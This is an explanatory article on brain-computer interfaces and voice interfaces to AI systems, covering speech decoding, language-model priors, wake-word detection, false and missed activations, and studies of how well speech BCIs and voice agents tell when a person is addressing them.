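# Brain-computer interfaces and voice interfaces to AI systems: intent, privacy, consent and manipulation

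## How brain and voice interfaces connect a person to an AI system

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into text, speech, cursor movement or another output. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain. A voice interface takes spoken language as input and usually answers in speech. Voice interfaces are in everyday use in phones, kitchen speakers, cars and glasses. BCIs that produce words are still experimental, and their users are mostly volunteers in clinical trials who have lost their speech to a stroke or to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement.

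A microphone picks up changes in air pressure, and an electrode picks up changes in voltage. In both cases, software has to infer from the signal which words the person meant. Increasingly, those words then go to an AI system, which answers a question or carries out a task. The easiest way to see the steps in between is to follow one request, such as "move my appointment to Thursday", through each interface.

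### From brain signal to words

A woman with ALS, for example, might have electrodes in the strip of cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. When she tries to say a sentence, her muscles hardly respond, but the neurons that normally control them still fire, and the electrodes detect the voltage changes.

Software first reduces the recording to *features*, a short list of numbers per electrode for each slice of a few hundredths of a second. For electrodes inside the cortex, a common feature is the number of times the voltage crossed a threshold, which roughly measures how much nearby neurons are firing. For electrodes on the surface of the cortex, engineers mostly use signal strength between 70 and 150 hertz. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review of speech BCIs, links that band to local neural firing and to the movements and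 sounds of speech.

The features go to the *decoder*, the trained model that maps a recorded signal to sounds, words or movements. In most recent speech BCIs, it is a neural network that gives the probability of each phoneme at each moment (phonemes are the smallest sound units that distinguish words, and English has about forty). To train the network, researchers show the woman a sentence on a screen and record the signal as she attempts to say it, but because she makes no clear sound, they don't know when each phoneme began. The standard solution is connectionist temporal classification, which lets the network learn from whole sentences without timing marks by adding up the probabilities of all the possible timings. If x is the recording and y the correct phoneme sequence, training minimises −log Σ p(π | x), where the sum runs over every moment-by-moment labelling π that reduces to y after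 merging repeats and then deleting blanks.

The output is an imprecise string of likely phonemes, so the decoder also uses a *language-model prior*, its expectation of which word sequences are likely regardless of the signal. In a simple version, the software gives each candidate sentence W the score log p(W | x) + α log p(W). The first term measures how well the sentence fits the recording, the second measures how ordinary it is as English, and engineers choose the weight α. After "move my appointment to", the prior makes "Thursday" far likelier than "thirsty", though the two sound alike. It helps little in choosing between "Thursday" and "Tuesday", so that choice depends on the recording. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that a strong prior can produce fluent sentences that the neural evidence barely constrains.

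A group at the University of California, Davis, built one of the best-known systems of this type. According to *A Lost Voice Regained*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the software generates candidate sentences, a language model ranks them, and a synthetic voice modelled on the participant's earlier voice reads out the top-ranked one. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, uses a similar process. ForkLog reported in March 2026 that Neuralink's software decodes phonemes, combines them into words and plays them in the patient's original voice.

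The Davis researchers have also published a decoder that skips text and turns brain activity into sound as the person tries to speak. With it, their participant could change his intonation and sing simple melodies. Neurotech Reports quotes them comparing their older brain-to-text system to text messaging, since the listener has to wait for the words. The newer decoder is faster, but because it emits sound at once, it has little chance to revise an early guess using later words.

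The user of a speech BCI sees or hears the output and adjusts how she tries to speak. The recorded signal also drifts from day to day as tissue grows around the electrodes and neurons drop in and out of range. Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore describe speech BCIs as systems in which user and decoder adapt to each other, and they include the burden of recalibration among the things evaluators should measure.

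### Attempted, inner and perceived speech

Decoding depends heavily on what the person is doing while the electrodes record. *Attempted speech* is trying to speak, with or without sound or visible movement. *Inner speech*, also called imagined speech, is saying words in the head without trying to speak. *Perceived speech* is language that the person hears or reads, which also produces brain activity that a decoder can use.

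Nearly all of the strong results for paralysed people come from attempted speech, which produces a lot of activity in the motor cortex. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe the neural correlates of imagined speech as weaker and more variable, and doubt that a decoder trained on spoken words will simply transfer to imagined speech. The two states overlap to some degree. In September 2026, the Texas company Paradromics announced that recordings from its first participant showed distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech, and that its researchers were studying where the two overlap and differ.

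Press coverage often fails to distinguish imagined speech from attempted speech. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, says Neuralink's system decodes imagined speech, whereas the Chinese commentator 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, describes a patient who tries to speak. Without a scientific paper from the company, "turns thoughts into words" is best read as loose wording for either.

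### What each sensor can pick up

**Penetrating arrays** are inserted into the cortex and record the firing of single neurons or small clusters of them, the most detailed signal available in people. The classic Utah array has up to 96 silicon needles. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts. An array samples only a tiny patch of brain. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that tissue reactions, small movements and electrode failures can degrade its signal over months or years.

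**Surface grids** (electrocorticography, or ECoG) lie on the cortex without piercing it. They cover a larger area and still record with millisecond timing, but their contacts, traditionally millimetres across, pick up the summed activity of many neurons and cannot isolate a single one. They also record mainly from the crowns of the brain's folds and miss much of the activity in the grooves. Thin depth electrodes, with roughly 5 to 18 contacts each, can reach the grooves. Surgeons place them for clinical reasons, usually before epilepsy surgery, so coverage differs from patient to patient.

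**Electrodes in a blood vessel** avoid opening the skull. The best-known example is Synchron's Stentrode, which Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) describes as an alternative to open-skull surgery. A vessel wall lies between the electrode and the neurons, which degrades the signal. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *融资3.45亿美元后，最“微创”的脑机Synchron卡在引线上* (2026) gives an average bandwidth of 233 hertz, stable over twelve months. Recording the shape of a single neuron's spike, which lasts about a thousandth of a second, takes a bandwidth of several thousand hertz. A signal like the Stentrode's can support choosing and clicking on a screen, but the fast speech results have come from penetrating arrays and surface grids.

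**Non-invasive methods** need no surgery, but their recordings are much more limited. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but neither locates it well, and blinks and jaw movements contaminate the recording. Researchers dispute whether anyone has decoded open-ended text from EEG. According to Khajehnejad and colleagues, the apparent success may come from the language model's prior, memorised sentences, quirks of the datasets, or a testing procedure that feeds the model the correct previous words.

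Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but it tracks blood flow, which lags the neurons by seconds. After hours of recording from one person, researchers have used it to reconstruct the gist of stories the person was hearing. fMRI needs a large scanner, depends heavily on the prior and is far too slow for conversation, so it is a research tool. The reconstructions show that brain recordings can carry information about meaning as well as mouth movements.

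### Wristbands and silent speech

Some devices detect nerve signals at the muscle. Since September 2025, Meta has sold its display glasses with a wristband that picks up electrical activity in the forearm muscles, so the wearer can give commands by pinching or swiping. Meta's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that people could also use such a band to write about 21 words a minute by moving a finger as though holding a pen. The decoder was trained on data from thousands of other people and needed no training data from the new wearer.

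Silent-speech devices detect words that a person forms without voicing them. AlterEgo, a headset that a group at the MIT Media Lab described in 2018, does this with electrodes on the jaw and face that pick up faint muscle signals.

Muscle sensors, such as those in wristbands, are a borderline case. They don't record brain activity, so they fall outside the definition of a BCI. But a group of muscle fibres fires when the nerve cell that controls it fires, so a good muscle recording is very nearly a recording of nerve output. Laws differ on whether muscle signals count as *neural data*, which means recordings of activity in the brain or nerves. In practice, muscle sensors differ from brain implants because they register only commands that the nervous system has already sent. They can record little or nothing of a sentence that someone merely thinks, with the face and jaw at rest.

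### From sound to an answer

A smart speaker's microphone is always on, and the device has to detect when somebody is talking to it. Most devices do this with a *wake word*, the phrase that makes a voice assistant start recording and sending audio, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". A small neural network on the device continually compares the most recent sound with the phrase, and the device discards audio that does not match. Apple's engineers explained in 2017 that the iPhone runs a tiny network continuously on a low-power chip. When the network's score passes a threshold, it wakes the main processor, which checks the same audio with a larger network. If engineers lower the threshold, the phone misses fewer real uses of the wake word but produces more *false activations*, in which a system records or produces output although the person was not addressing it.

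Once recording has begun, the system must judge when the person has finished speaking. The simple method separates speech from non-speech and waits for a gap. OpenAI's developer interface waits for half a second of silence by default. That works badly for someone who says "move my appointment to", stops to look at the calendar, and then adds "Thursday". Newer detectors also use the words so far to estimate whether the sentence is complete, and wait longer if it seems incomplete.

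The older design then passes the audio through a chain of three models. A speech recogniser turns it into text, much as the brain decoder does, by extracting features, running them through a neural network and applying a model of which word sequences are likely. The steps are similar because speech BCI researchers took many of their methods, including connectionist temporal classification, from speech recognition. A language model reads the transcript and writes a reply or calls another program, such as the calendar. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

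The chain is easy to inspect because there is a transcript in the middle, but it is slow, and the transcript drops the speaker's tone, hesitation and laughter. OpenAI put the average delay of ChatGPT's original voice mode at 2.8 seconds with one model and 5.4 seconds with a stronger one. In May 2024 the company introduced GPT-4o, a single model trained on text, images and audio together, which responds in 0.32 seconds on average, about as fast as a person replies in conversation.

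Newer voice models take in and produce audio directly. A separate network compresses sound into a stream of discrete codes, the main model predicts the next codes as a text model predicts the next word, and the compression network turns the predicted codes back into sound. Moshi, released by the French laboratory Kyutai in 2024, handles the user's audio and its own output as two parallel streams, so it can process speech while producing it and needs no strict turns. These models answer from the audio, but any transcript the user sees may come from a different model running alongside. The two can disagree, which makes it harder to check afterwards how the model interpreted the user's speech.

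Consumer products combine these elements in different ways. In 2025, Amazon began replacing the older Alexa, which matched requests to a fixed set of commands, with Alexa+, which starts with a wake word and then passes the request to large language models that can operate other services. Users usually start ChatGPT's voice mode and Google's Gemini Live with a tap, and the session stays open until they end it, so they don't need a wake word for each request. Meta's glasses respond to "Hey Meta". Dictation programs only produce a transcript, though many use a language model to tidy the wording. Companies also use voice agents on their telephone lines, so callers reach an AI system without having chosen a voice product.

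### Where the AI sits

These interfaces use AI in three places. A decoder turns the signal into candidate sounds or words, and a component that predicts likely words chooses among them. An AI assistant or agent then receives the result. An agent can take steps of its own, such as opening a calendar and changing an entry, as well as reply.

A voice assistant normally has all three parts: a decoder, a prior, and an AI system that receives the output. In a direct audio model, one network does all three jobs, so it is hard to separate mishearing a person from misjudging what they wanted. Speech BCIs nearly always have the decoder and the prior, but their output usually goes to another person, who can ask "did you say Tuesday?", whereas an AI agent may change the appointment without asking. The difference between the two kinds of interface is shrinking. 虎嗅网 notes that Synchron has used OpenAI's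 models to extend what its users can do, and Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, called his company's implant "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI". However, Angle was selling a product, and the demonstration his company was announcing consisted of conversation with people.

### Who has these devices in late 2026

The usual measure of accuracy for speech systems is *word error rate*, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person intended. If a user means "move my appointment to Thursday" and the screen shows "move my appointment to Tuesday", one word in five is wrong and the rate is 20%. The measure treats all words alike, so a harmless slip such as "the appointment" for "my appointment" would also give 20%.

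Published results have improved quickly by this measure. *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*, in Scientific American, describes a system with a 50-word vocabulary in 2021 and two systems in 2023 that still got about one word in four wrong. The Stanford system decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation, with a 23.8% error rate on a 125,000-word vocabulary. The University of California, San Francisco system used a surface grid and reached 78 words a minute, according to 江流川. The Davis group then reported 97.5% of words correct with a 125,000-word vocabulary, in a study that ran for 84 sessions over 32 weeks, according to Yehya, writing for the university. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the participant, known as T15, has since used the system at home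 for about two years.

On 28 October 2026 Neuralink released early figures from VOICE, its speech-restoration trial. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% on a 125,000-word vocabulary. The trial is to enrol about six people, and its main measure is harm from the device or the surgery in the first twelve months, with speech performance secondary, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). Neuralink has published no paper and has not said what kind of task the participant did. 江流川 adds that nobody outside the company knows whether 75 is a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading set sentences. The task matters because copying a prompt is much easier than talking freely. If the result holds up, its novelty is the speed in the first week of use, because the Davis system already had a lower error rate.

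Neuralink's videos are even weaker evidence. In one from September 2026, a man tells his partner "I love you" through the implant. The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) describes him starting the system, thinking the phrase and confirming it, and identifies him as Kenneth Shock, but Quintet's *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (2026) names him as Terry, the trial's third participant. The Paradromics announcement is more informative because its participant answered open questions and talked to her grandchildren by telephone, as well as copying sentences. But she can still speak to some extent, and the company reported a few error-free sentences rather than an error rate for a whole session.

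Most people with implants so far have used them to control a cursor or another device, not to decode speech. Neuralink reports more than 30 participants across its studies. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the large study that a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has only permitted a study and the implant remains investigational. Ten people received Synchron's first-generation Stentrode, the longest-serving for more than five years. On 12 November, however, Synchron paused enrolment for the second generation because of a problem with the lead that joins the electrodes to the implanted electronics. It said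 that it had found no safety hazard and that the FDA had not asked for the pause.

Some implants also stimulate the brain. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports that a stroke patient used an implant from the German company Cortec both to receive stimulation to aid recovery and to control a computer. Safety evidence across all these designs is patchy. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped and that long-term follow-up was incomplete, and declined to call any type of implant generally safe.

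Healthy people have no comparable access. They can buy muscle-sensing wristbands and EEG headbands for sleep or meditation, and companies such as Merge Labs hope to offer them a much faster link to AI. For now, nearly everyone who talks to an AI system uses a microphone.

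## Telling whether the person is addressing the machine

Suppose a woman in her kitchen says "move my appointment to Thursday". Her smart speaker should act if she is talking to it, but not if she is on the phone to her dentist's receptionist, even though the words are the same, a recogniser would get them all right, and her wish is clear. The party she is *addressing* is the one she means her words for. Whom someone is addressing is separate from what they say and what they want. Somebody who says "Alexa... oh, never mind" has addressed the device but wants nothing from it.

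Engineers call the voice version of this problem device-directed speech detection. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (Chi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) defines it as separating a user's queries to a voice assistant from background speech and side conversations. Sometimes the sound alone isn't enough to tell whom a person is addressing. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "turn that on" and "do it again", which people say the same way to each other and to machines, so only the preceding seconds can show who was meant. Often the sound does help, because people tend to talk to devices more loudly and slowly than to each other, and with a wider range of pitch. These differences may fade as assistants get better at understanding ordinary speech and users stop speaking carefully.

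Similarly, the software in a speech BCI must work out whether the user is trying to say something or is listening, reading, remembering or laughing.

### Two errors and one threshold

The opposite error to false activation is *missed activation*, in which the person addresses the system and it does nothing. A typical detector gives each stretch of signal a score s and responds if s reaches a threshold τ. The false activation rate is then P(s ≥ τ | not addressed), and the miss rate is P(s < τ | addressed). Because some requests score lower than some stray remarks, raising τ cuts false activations but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both, engineers need a score that better separates requests from stray remarks, which means a better model, a better microphone or more context.

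In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) measured the trade-off at Samsung between blocking accidental activations and blocking real requests. They used 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, 1,309 of which human annotators had marked as unintended. A language model estimated how likely each activation was to be accidental, and the software blocked those that reached a threshold. At 0.85, it blocked 6 of 100 clearly recorded real requests, and 21% of real requests with background noise, odd pronunciation or similar problems, but still let through 44.7% of the accidental activations. At 0.95, it blocked none of the clearly recorded requests but let through 97.2% of the accidental activations.

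The Samsung researchers then added a layer that learns from what users do next, such as saying "stop" or repeating a command. At a threshold of 0.90, the layer reduced the share of accidental activations let through from 74.6% to 59.3% and blocked slightly fewer real requests. The test data included some of the cases the layer had learned from, so the true gain is probably smaller.

The right threshold for responding depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that the person is addressing the system, and let c_F and c_M measure how bad a false activation and a miss are. The expected loss is (1 − p)c_F from responding and p·c_M from staying silent, so the system should respond only when p > c_F/(c_F + c_M). If a false activation is four times as bad as a miss, p has to exceed 0.8. Kim and colleagues frame their system in terms of a similar ratio, but they measure a false activation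 by the computing power wasted on audio that the system should have discarded. A person whose private conversation was sent to a server would consider the false activation worse than that.

The share of a device's recordings that were never meant for it also depends on how often people address it. In an invented example, a household gives a speaker 30 commands a day and produces 5,000 other stretches of speech within its range, including television. The detector catches 95% of commands and wrongly accepts 0.1% of everything else. On an average day it makes 28.5 recordings of real commands and 5 of other speech, so about 15% of its recordings (5 out of 33.5) were not meant for the machine. If the household gives only five commands a day, the same detector makes 4.75 wanted recordings and 5 unwanted ones. Buyers can therefore learn little from even a low error rate unless they know how often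 they will use the device.

### Wake words

A wake word makes the problem much easier, because the user has to announce that she is addressing the device. Detecting the word is still hard on cheap hardware, and manufacturers therefore check it twice. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained full access to the software on an Amazon Echo and worked out how the check runs:

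- A small model on the Echo, under 2 megabytes in size, scores the incoming sound from 0 to 1. Between 0.1 and 0.57 the device logs a near miss and uploads nothing.
- Above 0.57 the light comes on and the Echo starts sending audio, beginning about half a second before the supposed wake word. While the device is playing music or in a call, the threshold drops to 0.43.
- A larger recogniser on Amazon's servers examines the same audio. If it finds no wake word, it orders the Echo to stop.

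The whole exchange takes a second or two, and at least that much speech has left the house by then, so the second check shortens a false recording but doesn't prevent it. If the server makes the same mistake as the device, the device can go on to send ten seconds or more of speech.

Schönherr's team then put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, with light sensors on their indicator lamps to detect activations, and played them thirteen 24-hour samples of television, news and recorded speech. "Alexa" produced 99 accidental triggers, or roughly one every three hours. Microsoft's Cortana produced 197, Google's speaker 16 and Apple's HomePod 8. "A lesson" and a car horn in *The Simpsons* triggered Alexa, and "a city" triggered Siri. The servers accepted about half of the accidental triggers, but the share varied by wake word, and Microsoft's servers accepted only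 8 of Cortana's 197.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (*When Speakers Are All Ears*, 2020) played 134 hours of television drama and comedy to a similar set of speakers, up to twelve times over. They found no evidence of constant recording. The worst devices activated by mistake 0.40 times an hour on average, and Google's speaker reached 0.95 an hour during *The West Wing*, which has dense dialogue. Nearly every activation that lit up the device also sent audio to the cloud, and a tenth of the HomePod's activations lasted ten seconds or more. Unclear or foreign speech activated the devices more often, so people with strong accents may be recorded by mistake more than others.

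The two studies found very different false activation rates for the HomePod. Dubois and colleagues counted 0.38 an hour, while Schönherr and colleagues found 8 in 312 hours of audio, or about 0.03 an hour. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Schönherr's team kept only triggers that they could reproduce on replay, and Dubois and colleagues found that most accidental activations appeared in fewer than a quarter of their runs. The software versions and the rooms also differed.

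These counts are out of date, because manufacturers have since replaced both the detectors and the assistants behind them. The Samsung data show that the problem persists, but they don't give a rate for ordinary homes, because the researchers assembled them for testing. Google says that once the device activates, the recording may include a few seconds from before the wake word. If the user has left activity saving on, Google stores unintended interactions in the account history and treats them like normal ones, although by default it does not keep the audio. Saying "Hey Google, that wasn't for you" deletes the latest one, but this helps only users who notice the mistake. Users can also make the detector less sensitive. Accidental recordings have also led to lawsuits, and attackers can trigger a device deliberately, but both problems involve more than a detector's error rate.

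### Listening without a wake word

Telephone agents and open sessions such as ChatGPT's voice mode have no wake word, so once a session starts, any sound that reaches the microphone might be a request. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested models from three companies with simulated customers of shops, airlines and telephone companies, who sometimes coughed, murmured "mm-hmm" or spoke to somebody else. It measured selectivity, which is how often each model rightly ignored such sounds, and responsiveness, which is how reliably the model replied to the caller and gave way to interruptions.

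| Model from | Selectivity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6% | 100% |
| Google | 54% | 69% |
| xAI | 57% | 83% |

OpenAI's model responded to nearly everything, so it missed nothing. In one run with Google's model, the caller said "Give me a moment" as an aside, and the agent broke off its sentence to reply "Sure, take your time." The threshold for responding doesn't fully explain the differences between models, since xAI's model beat Google's on both measures. But it also interrupted the caller 84 times per 100 turns.

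With more people in the room, voice agents are much worse at telling when someone is addressing them. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) put 12 voice agents into four-way conversations with three synthetic human voices. Most agents answered nearly every time one of the voices asked them by name for their opinion. In a two-team game, the agent had to speak after one particular player and stay silent after the others. It should have spoken in half of the trials, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime scored 48.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Live scored 52.6%.

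The game itself was not too difficult for these models. With a single human player, GPT-Realtime scored 76%. A text model given a perfect transcript of the four-way game scored 49%, but 98% when the transcript also showed which voice had spoken each line. The agents did poorly with several players because they could not tell from the audio who was speaking. Warning them that several people might be present did not help them take turns. The recordings had no background noise or overlapping speech, so a real dinner table would probably be harder.

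Developers are working on detectors for speech addressed to the machine. In *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), a voice model tested by its own developers still replied to 17% of remarks that the user made to someone else and to 10% of background speech. Kim and colleagues, of the start-up Attention Labs, built a small program that filters speech before it is transcribed. On 60 hours of their own recordings, it caught 83% of the speech addressed to the device, and 89% of the speech it passed on was addressed to the device. With a camera as well, these figures rose to 93% and 97%. When the researchers removed the part that tracks the last few seconds of interaction, the F1 score, which combines the two figures, fell from 0.95 to 0.57. They had deliberately filled the test with ambiguous remarks, so recent context may matter less elsewhere. The 89% would be lower in a home where a smaller share of the talk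 is addressed to the machine, for the same reason as in the household example above.

A person who pauses is usually still addressing the machine and hasn't finished. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measured how long an agent must wait to avoid interrupting Turkish speakers, whose median pause inside a turn lasted half a second. With a fixed timer, an agent that interrupts no more than 10% of those pauses has to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn. Adding a language model that judged whether the words so far sounded complete saved only about a tenth of a second. *People Making Conversation* (2026) found that GPT Realtime took over during 5% of pauses shorter than 0.8 seconds and 69% of pauses longer than 2.5 seconds. It seems to tolerate short pauses mostly because its reply arrives after the speaker has started again. Voice agents can also fail to respond when they should. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*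 (2026), Gemini Live 3.1 gave no response in 22 scenarios, while the Ultravox model interrupted the user in 47.9% of turns.

Users adapt when a voice interface stops speaking at the small sounds people make to show they are listening. *Everything Counts* (2025) follows a woman whose sounds of this kind kept cutting off ChatGPT's speech. After several cut-offs, she stopped making them.

### Telling speaking from listening in the brain

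Most speech BCIs have no wake word. The electrodes record continuously, and the software has to detect when the user tries to speak. This is harder when the user is listening to someone, because most of these devices record from the sensorimotor cortex, which controls and senses the lips and tongue but also becomes active when a person hears speech.

Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, tested how much trouble this causes. Their five participants were epilepsy patients who had electrode grids on the surface of the brain before surgery. In one task they said the syllables "do, re, mi, fa, so, la, ti", aloud or mimed. In another they watched and listened to a woman saying the same syllables. The researchers trained a decoder on each participant's own speech and silence. It correctly identified 85% of the spoken syllables and rests, against 63% by chance,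 and mistook only 0.7% of the rests for speech.

They then ran the same decoder on the listening recordings, where any syllable it produced was a false activation. It mistook 36.6% of the heard syllables for spoken ones, ranging from 4% in one participant to 93% in another. Hearing was only part of the cause, since the decoder also fired during 23.3% of the silent periods in the listening task. Brain signals drift, and some participants had done the two tasks on different days. After the researchers rescaled each recording against its own rest periods, the decoder still mistook 21.1% of heard syllables for spoken ones (range 1.4 to 40%) and fired during 7.5% of the silent periods.

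Even the 0.7% error rate would be a nuisance in daily life. Schippers' team used 0.7-second windows, and an hour contains about 5,100 of them. If a decoder misread 0.7% of these independently, it would speak about 37 times in an hour when the user said nothing. Practical systems combine evidence over time to avoid this. Schippers and colleagues warn that carers may start to ignore a device that often talks by mistake.

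The activity differs between speaking and listening, however. Listening engaged fewer sites, and a classifier trained to sort the recordings into speaking, listening and rest was right about 92% of the time, against 68% by chance. A BCI could therefore decode words only when it detects that the user is speaking.

Unlike the people who need speech BCIs, these participants could all speak. They heard their own voices while training the decoder aloud, so it may have learned partly from the brain's response to sound. That would inflate its accuracy and make it more likely to respond to somebody else's voice. A silent user would not give it that cue. The mimed syllables are a closer match to a silent user's speech, but a decoder trained on them still mistook 16% of heard syllables for produced ones after rescaling. Miming with a healthy mouth also differs from attempting to speak after a stroke.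 The training sets were small, and the decoder handled isolated syllables that the researchers had already cut out of the recording, whereas a working device has to find the start of speech itself.

Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, studied this problem in a man and a woman with long-term surface electrode grids, both unable to speak intelligibly after strokes. The researchers changed the usual design by training the detector on listening (and, for the woman, reading) as well as attempted speech, and by adding a second model. This model examined about four seconds of signal around each detected attempt and rejected the attempt if the signal looked like reading or listening. A third model then chose among ten words. The participants read articles and listened to podcasts between attempts, and in some sessions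 made no attempts.

The system never activated falsely in 63.2 minutes of reading and listening, and it detected 95.6% of the man's attempts and 98.0% of the woman's. It also did not activate during six minutes in which the man silently recalled memories in answer to questions. Its only false activation in the experiment came from a laugh. When the researchers reran the recordings without the two safeguards, false activations occurred as often as every 27 seconds for the woman and every three minutes for the man. The difference may be because 42 of her electrodes responded to speaking, listening and reading, compared with four of his.

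This is the best evidence so far that training can solve the listening problem for paralysed users, but it comes from only two people over about an hour. Even with no events in 63 minutes, the true rate could be nearly three an hour at the 95% confidence level, several times the worst average that Dubois and colleagues found for smart speakers. The ten-word vocabulary is probably a smaller limitation, because the detection models worked about as well offline on recordings with vocabularies of 104 and 1,024 words.

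Silva and colleagues also tried to decode which word a participant was reading, but did no better than chance. They could decode heard words only in the woman, and only from her temporal lobe, which processes sound. So a false activation of this kind of BCI would more likely attribute wrong words to the user than reveal what she was reading or hearing.

Other researchers are looking for a signal of the intention to speak. Prakash, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding speech intent from non-frontal cortical areas*, recorded from the temporal and parietal lobes of nine surgical patients who could speak normally. In the last tenth of a second before the voice began, their decoder distinguished the intention to speak from silence with about 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With a longer stretch of signal, it reached 67.5%. It also distinguished that intention from merely holding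 a word in mind, with 64% accuracy. The signal is far too weak to control a device by itself, but it could help people who can't use the standard recording sites because their frontal lobe is damaged. Researchers have also proposed a motor-intent signal, or a keyword that the user thinks, as a switch for the decoder.

Silva's second model adds a delay. In the experiment, the system waited three seconds or more after each detected attempt, though simulations suggested that one second would be enough for the man and two for the woman. The researchers asked both how they would trade delay against false activations. He preferred the careful system, with a delay of one or two seconds, in every setting. She wanted it for formal occasions such as a presentation at work, but in casual conversation she strongly preferred an immediate response with some false activations. The design can accommodate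 both preferences because the second model can be removed and its threshold adjusted.

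## Working out the words: decoding errors and language-model guesses

A system can correctly detect that someone is addressing it and still get her words wrong. One common form of the score that combines the recording with the language-model prior is

P(signal | words) × P(words)^α

where P(signal | words) is the probability of getting this recording if those were the words, and α is again the weight on the prior.

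### Weighing the signal against expectation

Suppose a brewer with ALS tries to say "I need to see the vat". The mouth makes nearly the same movements for "vat" and "vet", so the recording favours "vat" by only 3 to 1. "I need to see the vet" is much the commoner sentence, and the prior favours it by 9 to 1. With α = 1 the odds are 9 to 3 for "vet", and the system prints the wrong word with 75% confidence. The same recording gives different results with other weights:

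| Weight α | Odds, "vet" to "vat" | Output | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | "vat" | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | tie | 50% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | "vet" | 75% |
| 2 | 27 to 1 | "vet" | 96% |

The system assigns 75% confidence to the right word when it ignores the prior and 75% confidence to the wrong word when α = 1. The brewer can't tell from the percentage alone whether her brain activity or the statistical patterns of English produced the output.

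Lowering the language model's weight, α, would help the brewer but hurt most other people. If both probabilities are accurate, α = 1 gives the fewest errors overall, because three out of four recordings like this one come from people who meant "vet". But the prior's 9-to-1 odds in favor of "vet" reflect how the people who wrote its training text use the two words, and the brewer says "vat" much more often than they do.

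In practice the probabilities are not accurate, so engineers adjust the weight α. Older speech recognisers often used weights between 10 and 20 because they treated each hundredth of a second of sound as independent evidence, and so exaggerated how strongly the sound favoured one sentence. According to the textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition*, engineers usually try different weights on recordings not used in training and keep the one that works best.

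The best choice of the language model's weight also depends on signal quality. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026), researchers decoded two poems from magnetic recordings of 13 trained musicians' brain activity. An intermediate weight worked best for both listened and imagined speech, but imagined speech, where the neural evidence was weaker, required a larger contribution from the language model. When the researchers gave the language model the true preceding words, raising its weight always improved the results. When it had only the decoder's earlier output, too much weight made the results worse because one wrong word made another more likely.

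The prior also changes what the errors look like. Without it, an unsure decoder produces strings of phonemes that a listener can tell are nonsense. With it, the decoder often chooses a wrong sentence because it is more ordinary than the right one, so the remaining errors tend to read well. The listener has trouble noticing an error like "I need to see the vet" because her own sense of what people usually say comes from the same language. The problem extends to systems that produce a voice directly. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, warns that their generative models can pull the output towards probable text and away from what the user intended.

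### How much comes from the signal

Researchers can measure how much a language model contributes by decoding the same recordings with different language models, or with none. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) did this for the Stanford system in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*. The neural network got 19.7% of phonemes wrong before any language model was applied. When the researchers decoded the recordings again with a better language model, the word error rate fell from 23.8% to 17.4% from the same phoneme estimates.

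Vocabulary size matters even more. When the participant used only 50 words, the word error rate was 9.1%, even though the phoneme error rate was slightly higher, at 21.4%. The benefit shrank quickly as the researchers enlarged the vocabulary and was gone by about 1,000 words. Readers can therefore tell little about how well a device reads the brain from its word error rate unless they also know the vocabulary and language model.

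Mandarin is a harder test because many characters share a syllable. It has roughly 1,300 syllables, counting tones, for 3,500 common characters, and *jiā* alone can stand for more than 20 characters, including those for "family", "plus" and "good". Even a decoder that identified every syllable correctly would need context to choose the character. Qian, Liu and colleagues (*Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, 2025) recorded from a 43-year-old woman who had a 256-electrode grid on the surface of her brain before epilepsy surgery. She read 394 different syllables aloud over 11 days, and the decoder identified 71.2% of them from the neural signal alone.

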